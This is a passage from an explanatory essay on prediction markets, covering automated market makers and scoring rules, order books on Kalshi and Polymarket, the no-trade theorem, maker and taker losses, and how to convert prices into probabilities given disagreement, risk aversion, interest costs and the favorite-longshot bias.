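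Abernethy and colleagues also give a recipe for building every market maker that meets the conditions. Choose a strictly convex function R over the possible price lists x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and set

C(q) = the maximum over x of x₁q₁ + … + xₙqₙ − R(x).

The list x that achieves the maximum is the list of current prices. Before any trading, all the q's are zero, so the prices are those that minimize R. As traders buy contracts on one outcome, the first part of the formula gives more weight to that outcome's price, which pushes it up, while R penalizes moving away from the starting prices. Choosing R(x) = b(x₁ ln x₁ + … + xₙ ln xₙ) produces the LMSR.

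The sponsor's worst loss is the highest value of R when one price is 1 and the rest are 0, minus the lowest value of R at any prices. For the LMSR, the highest value is 0 and the lowest is −b ln n, which occurs when all the prices are equal, so the worst loss is again b ln n.

The function R is the same convex curve G that generates the scoring rules. Its tangents give a scoring rule, and the recipe above turns it into a market maker. Chen and Vaughan (2010) proved in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* that this match between scoring rules and market makers is one-to-one when the curve is smooth and strictly convex. For each outcome, a trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 earns the same amount under the scoring rule as under the matching market maker. The two can differ only when a price is exactly 0 or 1.

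For the quadratic rule with a maximum payment of 1 dollar, G is 0.75 at a probability of one half and 1 at a probability of 0 or 1, so a market maker based on this rule can lose at most 25 cents in total, however many people trade. Using the same rule to pay one forecaster who knows nothing and reports one half costs 75 cents.

The V-shaped curve that best rewarded a single piece of research does not qualify, because its sides are straight. If a sponsor used it, the program would sell one contract at 50 cents and then raise the price directly to 1 dollar. That is a good way to pay for one answer, but the price could never settle at 70 cents, which would indicate a 70% probability.

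### What the subsidy can buy

Chen and Pennock proved that, among market makers that treat all outcomes alike and have smoothly changing prices, none has the same worst loss as the LMSR and a price that is harder to move at every level. A market with two outcomes that starts at 0.5 shows why, if the price is plotted against the number of contracts sold on the outcome that eventually occurs. Each contract costs the sponsor 1 dollar minus the price the buyer paid, so the worst loss is the area between the price curve and the line at 1 dollar. A price that is harder to move at every level climbs more slowly, which makes that area larger.

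The sponsor can only decide where to spend the subsidy. The table below compares three market makers with the same worst-case loss of 69.3 dollars. Chen and Pennock derived the third by modeling a trader with logarithmic utility, who values each extra dollar in inverse proportion to current wealth.

| Market maker | Contracts needed to move the price from 0.50 to 0.51 | Contracts needed to move it from 0.990 to 0.995 |
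|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| LMSR | 4.0 | 69.8 |
| Logarithmic utility | 2.8 | 290 |

The quadratic market maker guarantees a minimum resistance to trades at every price with the smallest possible worst-case loss. An LMSR with b = 100 has its lowest resistance at 50 cents and can lose up to 69.3 dollars. A quadratic market maker that matches that resistance can lose at most 50 dollars. But its price rises in a straight line until it reaches 1 dollar, after which the program offers to sell contracts for the most they could pay out. LMSR prices never reach 0 or 1 dollar, so a trader who thinks a near-certainty is slightly mispriced can always expect to profit by correcting it.

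Chen and Vaughan also found the LMSR's price formula in a machine learning algorithm, Randomized Weighted Majority. The algorithm combines the advice of n experts over many rounds and gives each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially with the expert's past losses. If each loss counts as a sale of contracts on that expert, the weights are exactly LMSR prices. Chen and Vaughan used the market maker's maximum loss of b ln n to rederive a known guarantee for the algorithm. Over T rounds, with losses between 0 and 1 in each, its total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most 2√(T ln n). For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the difference is at most about 0.03 per round.

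Chen and Vaughan suggest that this connection helps explain why such markets forecast well. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the losses, so it limits how much the program can lose to traders whether or not they know anything. The accuracy of the price still depends on what they know and how much they are willing to stake on it.

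## Order books and the question of who pays the informed

Kalshi and Polymarket run order books, and no sponsor has agreed to lose money to the best-informed traders. Apart from fees and small incentive payments, every dollar one trader wins comes from another trader.

A maker posts an offer and waits, while a taker accepts the best offer already posted. An offer to buy is a bid, an offer to sell is an ask, and the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread. In an example from Polymarket, the best bid is 34 cents and the best ask is 40 cents. The site then displays the midpoint, 37%, as the probability, although nobody can trade at 37 cents. If the spread is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead.

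*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reproduces Kalshi's order book from May 7, 2025, for the claim that US consumer prices rose by more than 0.3% in April. Kalshi calls the usual contract Yes and also offers a No contract, which pays 1 dollar if the claim is false. A taker could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72. Only 105 Yes contracts were on offer at 32 cents, so someone who wanted 200 would have paid 33 cents for the other 95.

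Suppose Frank thinks 32 cents is too expensive and bids 30 cents for Yes. Grace expects low inflation and takes the other side, paying 70 cents for No. The exchange takes their combined dollar and creates one Yes contract for Frank and one No contract for Grace. Neither needed to own a contract beforehand. Since bidding 30 cents for Yes is equivalent to offering No at 70, Kalshi publishes only the bids, and readers can calculate the asks from them.

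Polymarket also lets anyone turn 1 dollar into a Yes and a No, or turn a pair back into 1 dollar. If sellers were asking 45 cents for Yes and 50 for No, a trader could buy both for 95 cents, redeem the pair and make a risk-free 5 cents. If buyers were bidding 55 and 50, the trader could create a pair for 1 dollar and sell it for 1.05. Such opportunities rarely last within one exchange, because the matching program treats an ask of 45 cents for Yes as a bid of 55 for No and matches it with the seller asking 50. The two prices still add up to only approximately 1 dollar. In the inflation book, buying both contracts cost 1.04 dollars and selling both brought in 96 cents. The 4-cent difference from 1 dollar in each case is the spread.

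Prices in an order book can also change on news without a trade. Feil and Nendel (2026), in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, point out that market makers can cancel or change their offers when they learn something, whereas an automated market maker's price changes only when somebody trades with it.

### An offer to bet is bad news

Someone who has good reason to expect a high inflation figure would like to buy Yes at 32 cents. But why would anyone sell it to them? Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions nobody would. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

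- Before the private information arrives, the traders have nothing left to gain from trading with one another. None of them enjoys risk, and anyone who wanted insurance already has it.
- They agree on what each piece of information would mean, in the sense that they assign it the same probability given each outcome.
- When they trade, it is common knowledge that everyone finds the trade acceptable. Each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

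Private information then gives them no reason to trade. Any trade they all accept leaves each of them indifferent, and if they are all strictly risk-averse, they do not trade.

The original version of the theorem does not require a common prior, meaning that everyone starts from the same probabilities, though summaries often assume one. Traders may start with different probabilities for the claim, provided that they have already bet on that difference. Traders in a new market have not yet made those bets, so their disagreement can produce some early trading. If they share a prior and have no risks to insure, the theorem applies as soon as the market opens.

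Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with two people who consider an even bet of 1 dollar. Call them Henry, who wins if the claim is true, and Iris, who wins if it is false. A signal has five possible values, and both know these probabilities:

| Signal | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Henry can tell only whether the signal is 1–2, 3–4 or 5. Iris can tell only whether it is 1, 2–3 or 4–5. Suppose it is 3. Henry knows it is 3 or 4 and gives the claim a two-thirds chance of being true. Iris knows it is 2 or 3 and gives it a two-thirds chance of being false. Each expects to make 33 cents, so both want to bet.

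Henry and Iris can also reason about each other's choices. Henry would refuse if he saw a 5, because the claim would then be 80% likely to be false. So if Iris saw "4 or 5" and Henry accepted, the signal would have to be 4, which gives her only a 25% chance of winning. She would therefore refuse whenever she saw "4 or 5". Henry's two-thirds chance depended on the signal possibly being 4, but he can work out that Iris would have refused in that case. If she accepts, he can infer that the signal is 3 and that the bet is a coin flip. Iris reaches the same conclusion by similar reasoning, so if they are even slightly risk-averse, they both decline.

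The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, after some information arrives, it could be common knowledge that everyone would accept a trade and someone would strictly gain from it. Then the traders could have agreed beforehand to make that trade if this situation arose and to do nothing otherwise. That agreement would have helped someone without hurting anyone, which contradicts the assumption that they had nothing left to gain from trading before the information arrived. The economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who joked that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

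Among such traders, private information is worth nothing to its owner. Nobody would spend 100 dollars on a computer run for the twin-prime count, because no other trader would take the other side of the bet. A market that pays people for finding things out therefore needs either a sponsor or participants who break the assumptions. Some of these participants may be hedging, like the exporter who loses 1,000 dollars if inflation exceeds 3% and might pay 42 cents for a contract worth 40. Kalshi's *Who are you trading with?* likewise describes hedgers as willing to pay a slight premium. Others may enjoy betting or overrate what they know.

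### Who loses money on Kalshi

Kalshi records which side of each trade was the maker and which the taker. Bürgi and colleagues used these records to study 46,282 contracts from 2021 through April 2025, leaving out those with less than $1,000 of trading. They took each contract's last price, along with prices at 24-hour intervals for up to ten days before, and calculated what a buyer on each side would have earned by holding to resolution. Makers lost 9.6% on average, while takers, who were the only ones paying fees at the time, lost 31.5%.

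Both sides can lose on average because these figures give every purchase the same weight, whether it cost 5 cents or 95. Suppose a Yes contract costs 5 cents and pays off 3% of the time. Its buyers lose 40% of their money on average, while the buyers of No, who paid 95 cents, gain about 2%. The simple average of the two returns is a loss of 19%, even though the Yes buyers' average loss of 2 cents per contract equals the No buyers' gain.

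Buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of the money they put in. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

Bürgi and colleagues explain the gap between makers and takers by self-selection. Traders with strong opinions take the posted price rather than risk missing the trade, while those with milder opinions hold out for a better one. Takers therefore tend to have more extreme beliefs and pay more. But self-selection alone would let makers profit at every price, and most of all on cheap contracts, which is the opposite of what happened. To fit the data, the three economists also had to assume that the average belief lies about 9% of the way from the true probability toward 50%, so that a claim with a true chance of 10% has an average belief of 13.6%. This fairly small misjudgment is enough to produce very large percentage losses. Such records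 make it hard to tell whether the losers are misjudging the odds or knowingly paying for entertainment, and the median trade of only $35 fits either explanation.

### The market maker's risk

Some makers post offers on both sides of a claim and hope to profit from the difference. In the inflation book, a maker who bought Yes at 28 cents from one trader and No at 68 cents from another would have paid 96 cents for a guaranteed dollar.

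Market makers risk losing money to traders who know more. When news breaks, their posted offers are out of date, and the fastest trader can accept one before the maker cancels it. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes how stock traders compete over microseconds to do this. Kalshi avoids the most predictable case by stopping trading in its inflation contracts just before the official release, but most news isn't scheduled.

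The standard remedy is to widen the spread, so that the maker's gains from uninformed takers pay for the losses to informed ones. Suppose a Yes contract is worth P cents on public information and the maker sells it at P + s. An uninformed buyer brings in s cents on average. A buyer who knows that the claim is true costs the maker 100 − P − s. If a share α of the buyers know, the maker breaks even when

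(1 − α) s = α (100 − P − s), which simplifies to s = α (100 − P).

If P is 50 cents and one buyer in five is informed, s must be 10 cents, so the maker bids 40 and asks 60. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, measured an average s of about 3 cents on Kalshi. By this formula, a spread that size covers the maker's losses only if no more than 6% of takers are informed. The formula assumes that informed traders know the answer for certain. The maker would lose less to traders who had only a hint.

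Bartlett and O'Hara then looked at what makers earned, using 41.6 million trades up to March 2026. They compared claims about a single company or person, where a few people may know the answer, with claims about economic statistics and market prices. Purchases moved prices more in the first group, as one would expect if more of the takers were informed. Yet makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in that group, against 0.82 in the second, before fees and assuming they held every contract until resolution.

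The money came from takers who were too fond of Yes. On claims about a single company or person, 61% of the contracts that takers bought were Yes, but claims that turned out true made up only 32.5% of the volume. Yes contracts priced in the forties paid off 37% of the time. The table shows what makers gained or lost on these claims, in millions of dollars:

| | From takers who bought Yes | From takers who bought No | Total |
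|---|---|---|---|
| Claim resolved false | +18.2 | −12.0 | +6.2 |
| Claim resolved true | −8.3 | +6.7 | −1.7 |

Some of the winning takers were just lucky, so the two negative entries overstate what informed traders made. But the table suggests that the optimists paid for everyone else's winnings, including the makers'.

This surplus doesn't protect makers in every market. On January 20, 2026, Kalshi traders were betting on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" during its earnings call. About three minutes in, the company's co-chief executive said "Warner Brothers", and the price of Yes rose to roughly 90 cents. Anyone who read Kalshi's rules carefully could see, without inside information, that they required the exact phrase. Over the next 40 minutes, takers who had noticed this bought 210,000 No contracts, while others bought 71,000 Yes contracts, and makers lost $85,407.

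### When a better forecast pays

A trader who forecasts better than the market still has to convert that into profit. With a market scoring rule this is automatic, since moving the price to one's own forecast earns exactly the improvement in score. In an order book, the trader must decide how much to buy. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, propose a rule based on the convex curve G behind the trader's chosen scoring rule: buy contracts in proportion to the slope of G at the forecast minus its slope at the price. For the quadratic rule and a single claim, this means 2(p − q) contracts, where p is the forecast and q the price, multiplied by whatever stake the trader likes. They proved that

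expected profit = improvement in score + divergence − slippage.

The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price, and for the quadratic rule it is (p − q)². Slippage is the extra cost of buying beyond the best offer.

If the price is 50 cents, the forecast is 90%, the true probability is 60% and the stake is 100, the trader buys 80 contracts. The forecast is less accurate than the price, so the first term is −8 dollars, but the divergence is 16 dollars, which leaves an expected profit of 8 dollars before slippage. The trader expects a profit because the forecast and the true probability are both above the price.

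With three or more outcomes, a trader can also lose money using a forecast that is more accurate than the prices. In another of their examples, the prices are 10, 89 and 1 cents, the forecast is 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true probabilities are 5%, 10% and 85%. The forecast has a smaller squared error than the prices, but a trader who bets only on the outcome with the largest disagreement buys the first contract for 10 cents when it is worth 5. The rule from Gu and colleagues also sells the badly overpriced second contract, so it makes money on average. They proved that, apart from trivial variations, no other strategy guarantees an expected profit whenever the forecast scores better than the price, even with no slippage. In their tests on thousands of forecasts by AI models, the rule was the only strategy that reliably turned accuracy into profit.

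The spread discourages small corrections to the price. If the best bid is 28 cents and the best ask is 32, a trader who believes the probability is 31% would expect to lose money by taking either price. That trader could post a bid at 29 or 30, but would then be a maker and risk trading with someone who might know more.

### Questions that nobody trades

The twin-prime count probably doesn't attract many people who are willing to lose a little money, as elections and sports do. Hardly anyone's income depends on it, few people would bet on it for fun, and the most likely taker is someone who has already run the program. If four in five buyers know the answer, the break-even formula puts the bid at 10 cents and the ask at 90. Those prices drive away the remaining uninformed buyers, which raises the share of informed ones and widens the spread again, until no maker has a reason to post an order.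 On Polymarket, a new claim has no price until a bid for Yes and a bid for No add up to 1 dollar.

A market can also stay empty even when enough people are willing to trade. In the model that Bürgi and colleagues use, the same beliefs can lead to a busy market or a thin one. If makers expect a long wait, they hold out for better prices, which discourages takers and makes the wait long. Exchanges try to prevent this. According to Bartlett and O'Hara, Kalshi charges lower fees to designated firms that agree to keep offers posted on both sides, and pays other members small rewards for posting offers in selected markets.

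A question's importance doesn't ensure that informed traders get paid, because people who need the forecast can read the price without trading. A health ministry might value a good forecast of next winter's hospital admissions at millions of dollars, but traders receive none of that unless the ministry pays, for instance by subsidizing an automated market maker.

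## Getting from a price to a probability

A health ministry that sees a contract trading at 60 cents still has to decide what probability to plan for. If all traders shared one belief, cared only about expected profit and were paid immediately, the price would equal that belief, since at any other price they would all want the same side of the bet. But real traders disagree, dislike risk and have to wait for their money, so a price of 60 cents may not mean a probability of 60%.

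### When traders disagree

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, isolated the effect of disagreement by modeling traders who are risk-neutral, have equal budgets and are too small to move the price individually. Each trader therefore spends their whole budget on Yes if they think the price is too low, or on No if they think it is too high.

Each Yes contract needs a No contract on the other side, so the two groups must buy equal numbers. Let π be the price and s the share of traders whose belief is above it. For every dollar of average budget, the first group can afford s/π Yes contracts and the second (1 − s)/(1 − π) No contracts. These are equal only when

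s = π.

The price therefore equals the share of traders who think the claim's probability is higher than the price. If 100 traders have 100 dollars each and the price is 60 cents, 60 of them are buying Yes. They spend 6,000 dollars on 10,000 Yes contracts at 60 cents each, and the other 40 traders spend 4,000 dollars on 10,000 No contracts at 40 cents each.

The price shows how many traders are above 0.6, but not how far above. The average belief is lowest when the 60 buyers of Yes believe barely more than 0.6 and the 40 buyers of No think the claim is impossible. It is highest when the 60 are certain that the claim is true and the 40 believe barely less than 0.6:

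- lowest: π × π + (1 − π) × 0 = π² = 0.36
- highest: π × 1 + (1 − π) × π = 2π − π² = 0.84

Every average strictly between these limits is possible, because a population can mix the two patterns. The range is much narrower for prices near 0 or 100 cents. At 95 cents, for example, the average belief is between about 90% and just under 100%.

Unequal budgets change the result only slightly, since the price is then the share of money, rather than people, on the Yes side. Traders can also adjust their beliefs toward the price without changing it. For example, someone who believes the probability is 0.8, sees a price of 0.6 and lowers their estimate to 0.7 still spends their whole budget on Yes.

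### Traders who hold back

In Manski's model, traders stake everything they have if their beliefs differ even slightly from the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* with a model of more cautious traders. These traders have logarithmic utility, so an extra dollar is worth 1/wealth to each of them.

Suppose a trader with wealth y and belief q buys x Yes contracts. The trader ends up with y + x(1 − π) if the claim is true and y − xπ if it is false. The best x is the one at which the expected benefit of one more contract equals its expected cost:

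q(1 − π) / (y + x(1 − π)) = (1 − q)π / (y − xπ).

Solving for x gives

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)),

where a negative x means buying No. The number of contracts is proportional to the trader's wealth and to the gap between belief and price.

With two traders, one must buy as many Yes contracts as the other buys No contracts, so y₁(q₁ − π) + y₂(q₂ − π) = 0. The price is then

π = (y₁q₁ + y₂q₂) / (y₁ + y₂),

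the average belief weighted by wealth. Suppose Jack has 100 dollars and believes 90%, while Karen has 300 dollars and believes 50%. The price is (90 + 150)/400 = 0.60. At that price Jack wants 125 Yes contracts for 75 dollars, and Karen wants 125 No contracts for 50. If both were risk-neutral, the price would be 50 cents, because at anything higher Karen would put all her money into No, and Jack could not afford the other side.

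The same formula holds for any number of traders. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price is the simple average of the traders' beliefs. If past success has made the better forecasters richer, the wealth-weighted average may be a better forecast than the simple one.

The result depends on logarithmic utility. Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by He and Treich that no other member of the standard family of utility functions gives it in general. Traders who are less cautious than those with logarithmic utility tend to leave the price too close to 50%, while more cautious traders tend to push it too far toward 0% or 100%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the gap was usually within one percentage point when beliefs were spread evenly over a 10-point range. It was larger when beliefs were more spread out or the price was near 0% or 100%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz regard Manski's risk-neutral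 traders as the worst case.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared prices with people's actual beliefs. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought Bush was more likely to win. They calculated the average belief that would fit both numbers under 21 combinations of assumptions about how cautious traders were and how much their beliefs varied. The answers ranged from 54% to 59%. In a second test, they used 1.4 million forecasts from a football contest that scored players by the quadratic rule. Market prices for the same games were close to the average forecast and, where they differed, slightly more extreme. Both tests assume that traders hold roughly the same beliefs as the people surveyed.

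Marginal Revolution's blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) raised a different objection to Manski's first draft. The objection was that supporters of prediction markets claim the price is a good predictor, not that it equals the average belief, and that Manski had not offered a better way to combine what traders know. This is a fair answer where similar contracts have a track record. For a new kind of claim, a reader has only the theory to rely on, and Manski's range shows how much that theory assumes.

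### Contracts that pay in bad times

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also assumed that the claim's outcome affects traders' wealth only through the contract. This assumption fails for a claim such as "there will be a recession next year", because many traders would lose income or savings in a recession.

Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of a recession is 20%, and each trader would be a third poorer in one. With logarithmic utility, a dollar is then worth 1.5 times as much in a recession as otherwise. A small purchase at price π gains 1 − π per contract in a recession and loses π otherwise, so traders are indifferent when

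0.2 × 1.5 × (1 − π) = 0.8 × π,

which gives π = 0.3/1.1, or about 27 cents. Nobody thinks the probability is above 20%, but the contract also works as insurance, and the extra 7 cents is a risk premium. A contract on "no recession" costs 73 cents, less than its probability of 80%, because it pays when traders need the money least.

If a dollar is worth m times as much when the claim is true, the probability behind a price is

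p = π / (π + m(1 − π)).

A one-third loss of wealth is severe. If a recession would make traders only 5% poorer, the recession contract would cost 21 cents. The premium also requires that the same event would make traders with much of the market's money poorer. When a single exporter wants insurance against inflation, many unaffected traders can compete to sell it, which keeps the price near the probability. The twin-prime contract should have no risk premium, since hardly anyone's wealth depends on the count.

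### The favorite-longshot bias

Gamblers call an unlikely winner a longshot and a likely one a favorite. In many betting markets, longshots win less often than their prices imply and favorites win more often, so prices are too close to 50%. Economists call this the favorite-longshot bias.

Manski's model produces the favorite-longshot bias even when traders' beliefs are correct on average. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly between 80% and 100%, and the average, 90%, is the true probability. The price settles where it equals the share of traders whose beliefs are above it. Here that is about 83 cents, so the favorite is about 7 cents too cheap. Mukhtar Ali used the same reasoning in 1977 to explain betting on horses.

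*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) reviews several other explanations. People may give small probabilities too much weight. They may also start by treating every listed outcome as equally likely and adjust too little, which would make most outcomes too expensive in a market that lists ten temperature ranges. Prices may react too weakly to new information even when traders draw correct conclusions from those prices. Some gamblers may enjoy long odds. Whelan points out in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* that fees alone can also create a form of the bias in returns.

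The recent evidence on its direction conflicts. Bürgi and colleagues found the usual bias on Kalshi in markets of every size, though it was weaker in 2025. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million Polymarket trades and got three different answers for contracts bought below 10 cents:

| How they averaged | Average return on longshots |
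|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% |

The first figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%. The sign changes between the second and third rows because longshots tend to have lower returns in events that list many contracts. Suppose one event lists nine longshots that each lose half of their buyers' money, and another lists a single longshot that earns 60%. The average return is −39% over the ten contracts but +5% over the two events.

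Returns can also mislead someone who wants a probability. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted every contract equally, longshots lost money on average, even though they paid off 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. A pricing error of a tenth of a cent changes the return by 10% on a 1-cent contract but by about 1% on a 9-cent contract, so the cheapest contracts have the most influence on the average return.

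Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found longshot losses among both experienced and new accounts, among buyers who posted their own offers, and in markets without reported fees, so inexperience and fees can't be the whole explanation. The losses were clearest in politics and cryptocurrency, and absent in sports.

Estimates of bias in weather contracts depend heavily on the method. Bürgi and colleagues found the usual bias in these contracts on Kalshi, but Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found the opposite on the same exchange, with prices too extreme in the last two days before resolution. Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95, whereas about two-thirds of the prices that Bürgi and colleagues used were either 10 cents or less or 90 cents or more. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that weather longshots lost 25% when every contract was weighted equally but gained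 25% when every dollar was.

Timing explains some of the conflict. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) covers contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Two days before the day's peak temperature, longshots were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points. Six hours before it, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents paid out about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. A smooth correction fitted to prices up to May 2026 did not significantly improve forecasts in July.

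The Stochastic Parrot's automated analysis, *Polymarket's longshots are underpriced, not overpriced* (2026), covered 1,493 of Polymarket's most heavily traded markets. Longshots with an average price of 1.12 cents a week before closing came true 2.44% of the time. However, a longshot that begins to look likely attracts trading, so selecting markets by their final volume favors longshots that came true. That selection effect could produce this result even if the prices a week before closing were right.

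Politics has the most consistent pattern. Le found that political prices were too close to 50% on both exchanges, and suggests that traders with strong, opposing convictions may keep them there. Le's correction turns a price p into

p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b),

where b is estimated from past contracts of the same kind at the same distance from resolution. If b is above 1, the corrected probability is further from 50% than the price. For political contracts on Kalshi about a week before resolution, b was 1.83, which turns 70 cents into 83%. This simple version omits a second term that allows for a general tilt toward Yes or No. Le also estimates that about half of the variation in b between groups of contracts is noise, so small corrections are not worth making.

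### Money that waits

A trader who buys a contract can't use the money elsewhere until the claim resolves or they sell the contract. This hardly matters over a few days, but over several years it can leave large errors in the price.

Suppose a claim resolves in five years, a bank pays 4% a year, and the exchange pays no interest. A dollar in the bank grows to 1.04⁵ = 1.217 dollars. A risk-neutral trader who believes the claim has a 10% chance will buy Yes at price π only if the expected payment exceeds what the bank would pay on the same money:

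0.10 > 1.217π, so π < 0.082.

A No contract costs 1 − π, and the trader expects it to pay 90 cents. Buying it beats the bank only if

0.90 > 1.217(1 − π), so π > 0.260.

At any price between 8 and 26 cents, this trader does nothing. At 20 cents, the trader thinks the price is twice what it should be, but buying No for 80 cents would return an expected 90 cents in five years, while 80 cents in the bank would grow to 97. Even someone certain that the claim is false would not buy No until the price of Yes exceeded 18 cents. With one month left, the trader who puts the probability at 10% would buy Yes at any price below 9.97 cents and No whenever the price of Yes was above 10.3 cents.

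Page and Clemen state the same condition in terms of beliefs. If a dollar invested elsewhere grows to β dollars by the resolution date, traders who believe the probability is between 1 − (1 − π)β and πβ won't trade at price π. For our five-year contract at 20 cents, this range is from 3% to 24%. It extends 17 points below the price but only 4 above it, because No costs more than Yes and so ties up more money. When the price is low, waiting therefore discourages more sellers than buyers, which pushes the price up. The reverse happens at high prices, so a long wait generally moves prices toward 50%. The calculation assumes that traders hold their contracts until resolution. Someone who expects others to correct the price next month could profit sooner.

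Page and Clemen studied 1,787 markets that each lasted more than a month and found that prices were reasonably accurate near the market's close but too close to 50% long before it. Such records can't fully separate the cost of waiting from other problems with forecasting distant events, such as poor information.

Exchanges can reduce the cost by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. In February 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. If the exchange pays the same 4% as the bank and the price stays at 20 cents, a No contract bought for 80 cents earns 17 cents of interest over the five years. Its expected total is $1.07, compared with 97 cents from the bank, so the trader who believes the probability is 10% has a reason to buy it. But the exchanges pay interest on the contract's current value, not its purchase price, so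 if a contract falls from 50 cents to 25, the interest also falls by half.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested these policies in simulated markets, because few very long contracts have resolved since the policies began. Each market had ten traders, all run by the language model GPT-5.2, and each trader started with $10,000. Half were told to have a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one. The true probability was either 5% or 95%. Each trader privately saw the results of 200 random draws with that probability, then traded through an order book for ten rounds. Afterwards, the traders could put their remaining cash in a safe asset earning 4% a year or a risky one expected to earn 10%.

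Maresca varied two things, the time to resolution (four days or two years) and whether positions earned 4% interest, and ran 100 markets for each combination. The information was the same in all four:

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between final price and true probability, in percentage points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth held in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
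| Final spread, in cents | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Before rounding, the longer wait increased the pricing error by 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. Interest also brought most of the money back into the market. The small improvement in the final spread could be due to chance.

The increase in error is smaller than the roughly 6 points predicted by a theoretical model that Maresca adapted to this setup. One likely reason is that all ten traders had good information, so there was little error to correct. The range of uncorrected prices in our example shows how wrong a price can stay, but doesn't predict how wrong it will be at the start. Maresca left out traders with a low tolerance for risk because they rarely traded in pilot runs. Human traders may also respond differently. The result supports paying interest, particularly as a way to attract money, but doesn't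 establish that long-dated prices are accurate without it.

### A procedure for reading a price

A reader who wants a probability from a quoted price can go through these steps:

1. Take the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, and check that the contract's rules match the question of interest.
2. Look for a record of similar contracts at a similar distance from resolution. If it shows a large, consistent bias, correct for it with Le's formula and skip the next two steps, because past prices already include the usual effects of waiting and risk.
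3. If resolution is more than a few months away, calculate the range from 1 − (1 − π)β to πβ. When the exchange pays interest, base β on the difference between the rate available elsewhere and the exchange's rate.
4. If traders would be much poorer or richer when the claim is true, use the formula for the risk premium with a few plausible values of m.
5. Treat prices below 5 cents or above 95 as rough. A price of 2 cents is good evidence that a claim is unlikely, but weak evidence that it is twice as likely as one priced at 1 cent.

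The second step is enough for the inflation contract that cost 31 cents shortly before the December release. Le estimates b at 1.07 for financial and economic contracts between two days and a week from resolution, which changes 31% to 30%, too little to matter. The political contract at 70 cents becomes roughly 80%, allowing for the noise in b. For a five-year contract at 20 cents that pays no interest and has no record of comparable contracts, the procedure gives only a range, from about 3% to 24%.

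## Contracts on numbers and on combinations of events

A central bank usually wants a forecast of the inflation rate and some idea of how far off that forecast could be, not just the chance that inflation exceeds 3%.

A contract that pays in proportion to the number, often called an index contract, is one way to estimate it. Suppose the contract pays 10 cents for each percentage point of inflation, with a minimum of $0 and a maximum of $1. A risk-neutral trader whose forecast has a mean of 2.9% values it at 29 cents, so the price reveals the mean. The minimum and maximum hardly matter as long as inflation is almost certain to fall between 0% and 10%. The Iowa contracts on vote shares worked the same way.

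A contract can also keep its price fixed and let the threshold move. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call this spread betting, and sports bookmakers use it for the margin of victory. For example, each side stakes 50 cents on whether inflation will be above or below some figure, and the winner takes the dollar. If more money is bet on "above", the exchange raises the figure until the two sides balance. If traders share a forecast, the threshold settles at the median of that forecast, because they are indifferent between the sides when both are equally likely to win. If the "above" side stakes 25 cents and the "below" side 75, the threshold settles at the figure that inflation has a 25% chance of exceeding.

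The mean and the median can differ. If inflation has a 90% chance of being 2.8% and a 10% chance of being pushed to 4.8% by an oil shock, the median is 2.8% and the mean is 3.0%. A reader can't tell from either number that all the risk is toward higher inflation.

### Reading a ladder

An exchange can list a ladder of ordinary contracts on the same number, each with a different threshold. Suppose it lists five, on inflation above 2.6%, 2.7%, 2.8%, 2.9% and 3.0%, and the official figure is given to one decimal place.

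| Inflation figure | Price of "above this figure" | Probability of this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% or less | 0.92 | 8% |
| 2.7% | 0.75 | 17% |
| 2.8% | 0.45 | 30% |
| 2.9% | 0.18 | 27% |
| 3.0% | 0.05 | 13% |
| 3.1% or more | – | 5% |

The probability of each range is the difference between two neighboring prices. For example, the probability that inflation is above 2.7% but not above 2.8% is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. The median is 2.8%, because the chance of exceeding a threshold falls below one half there.

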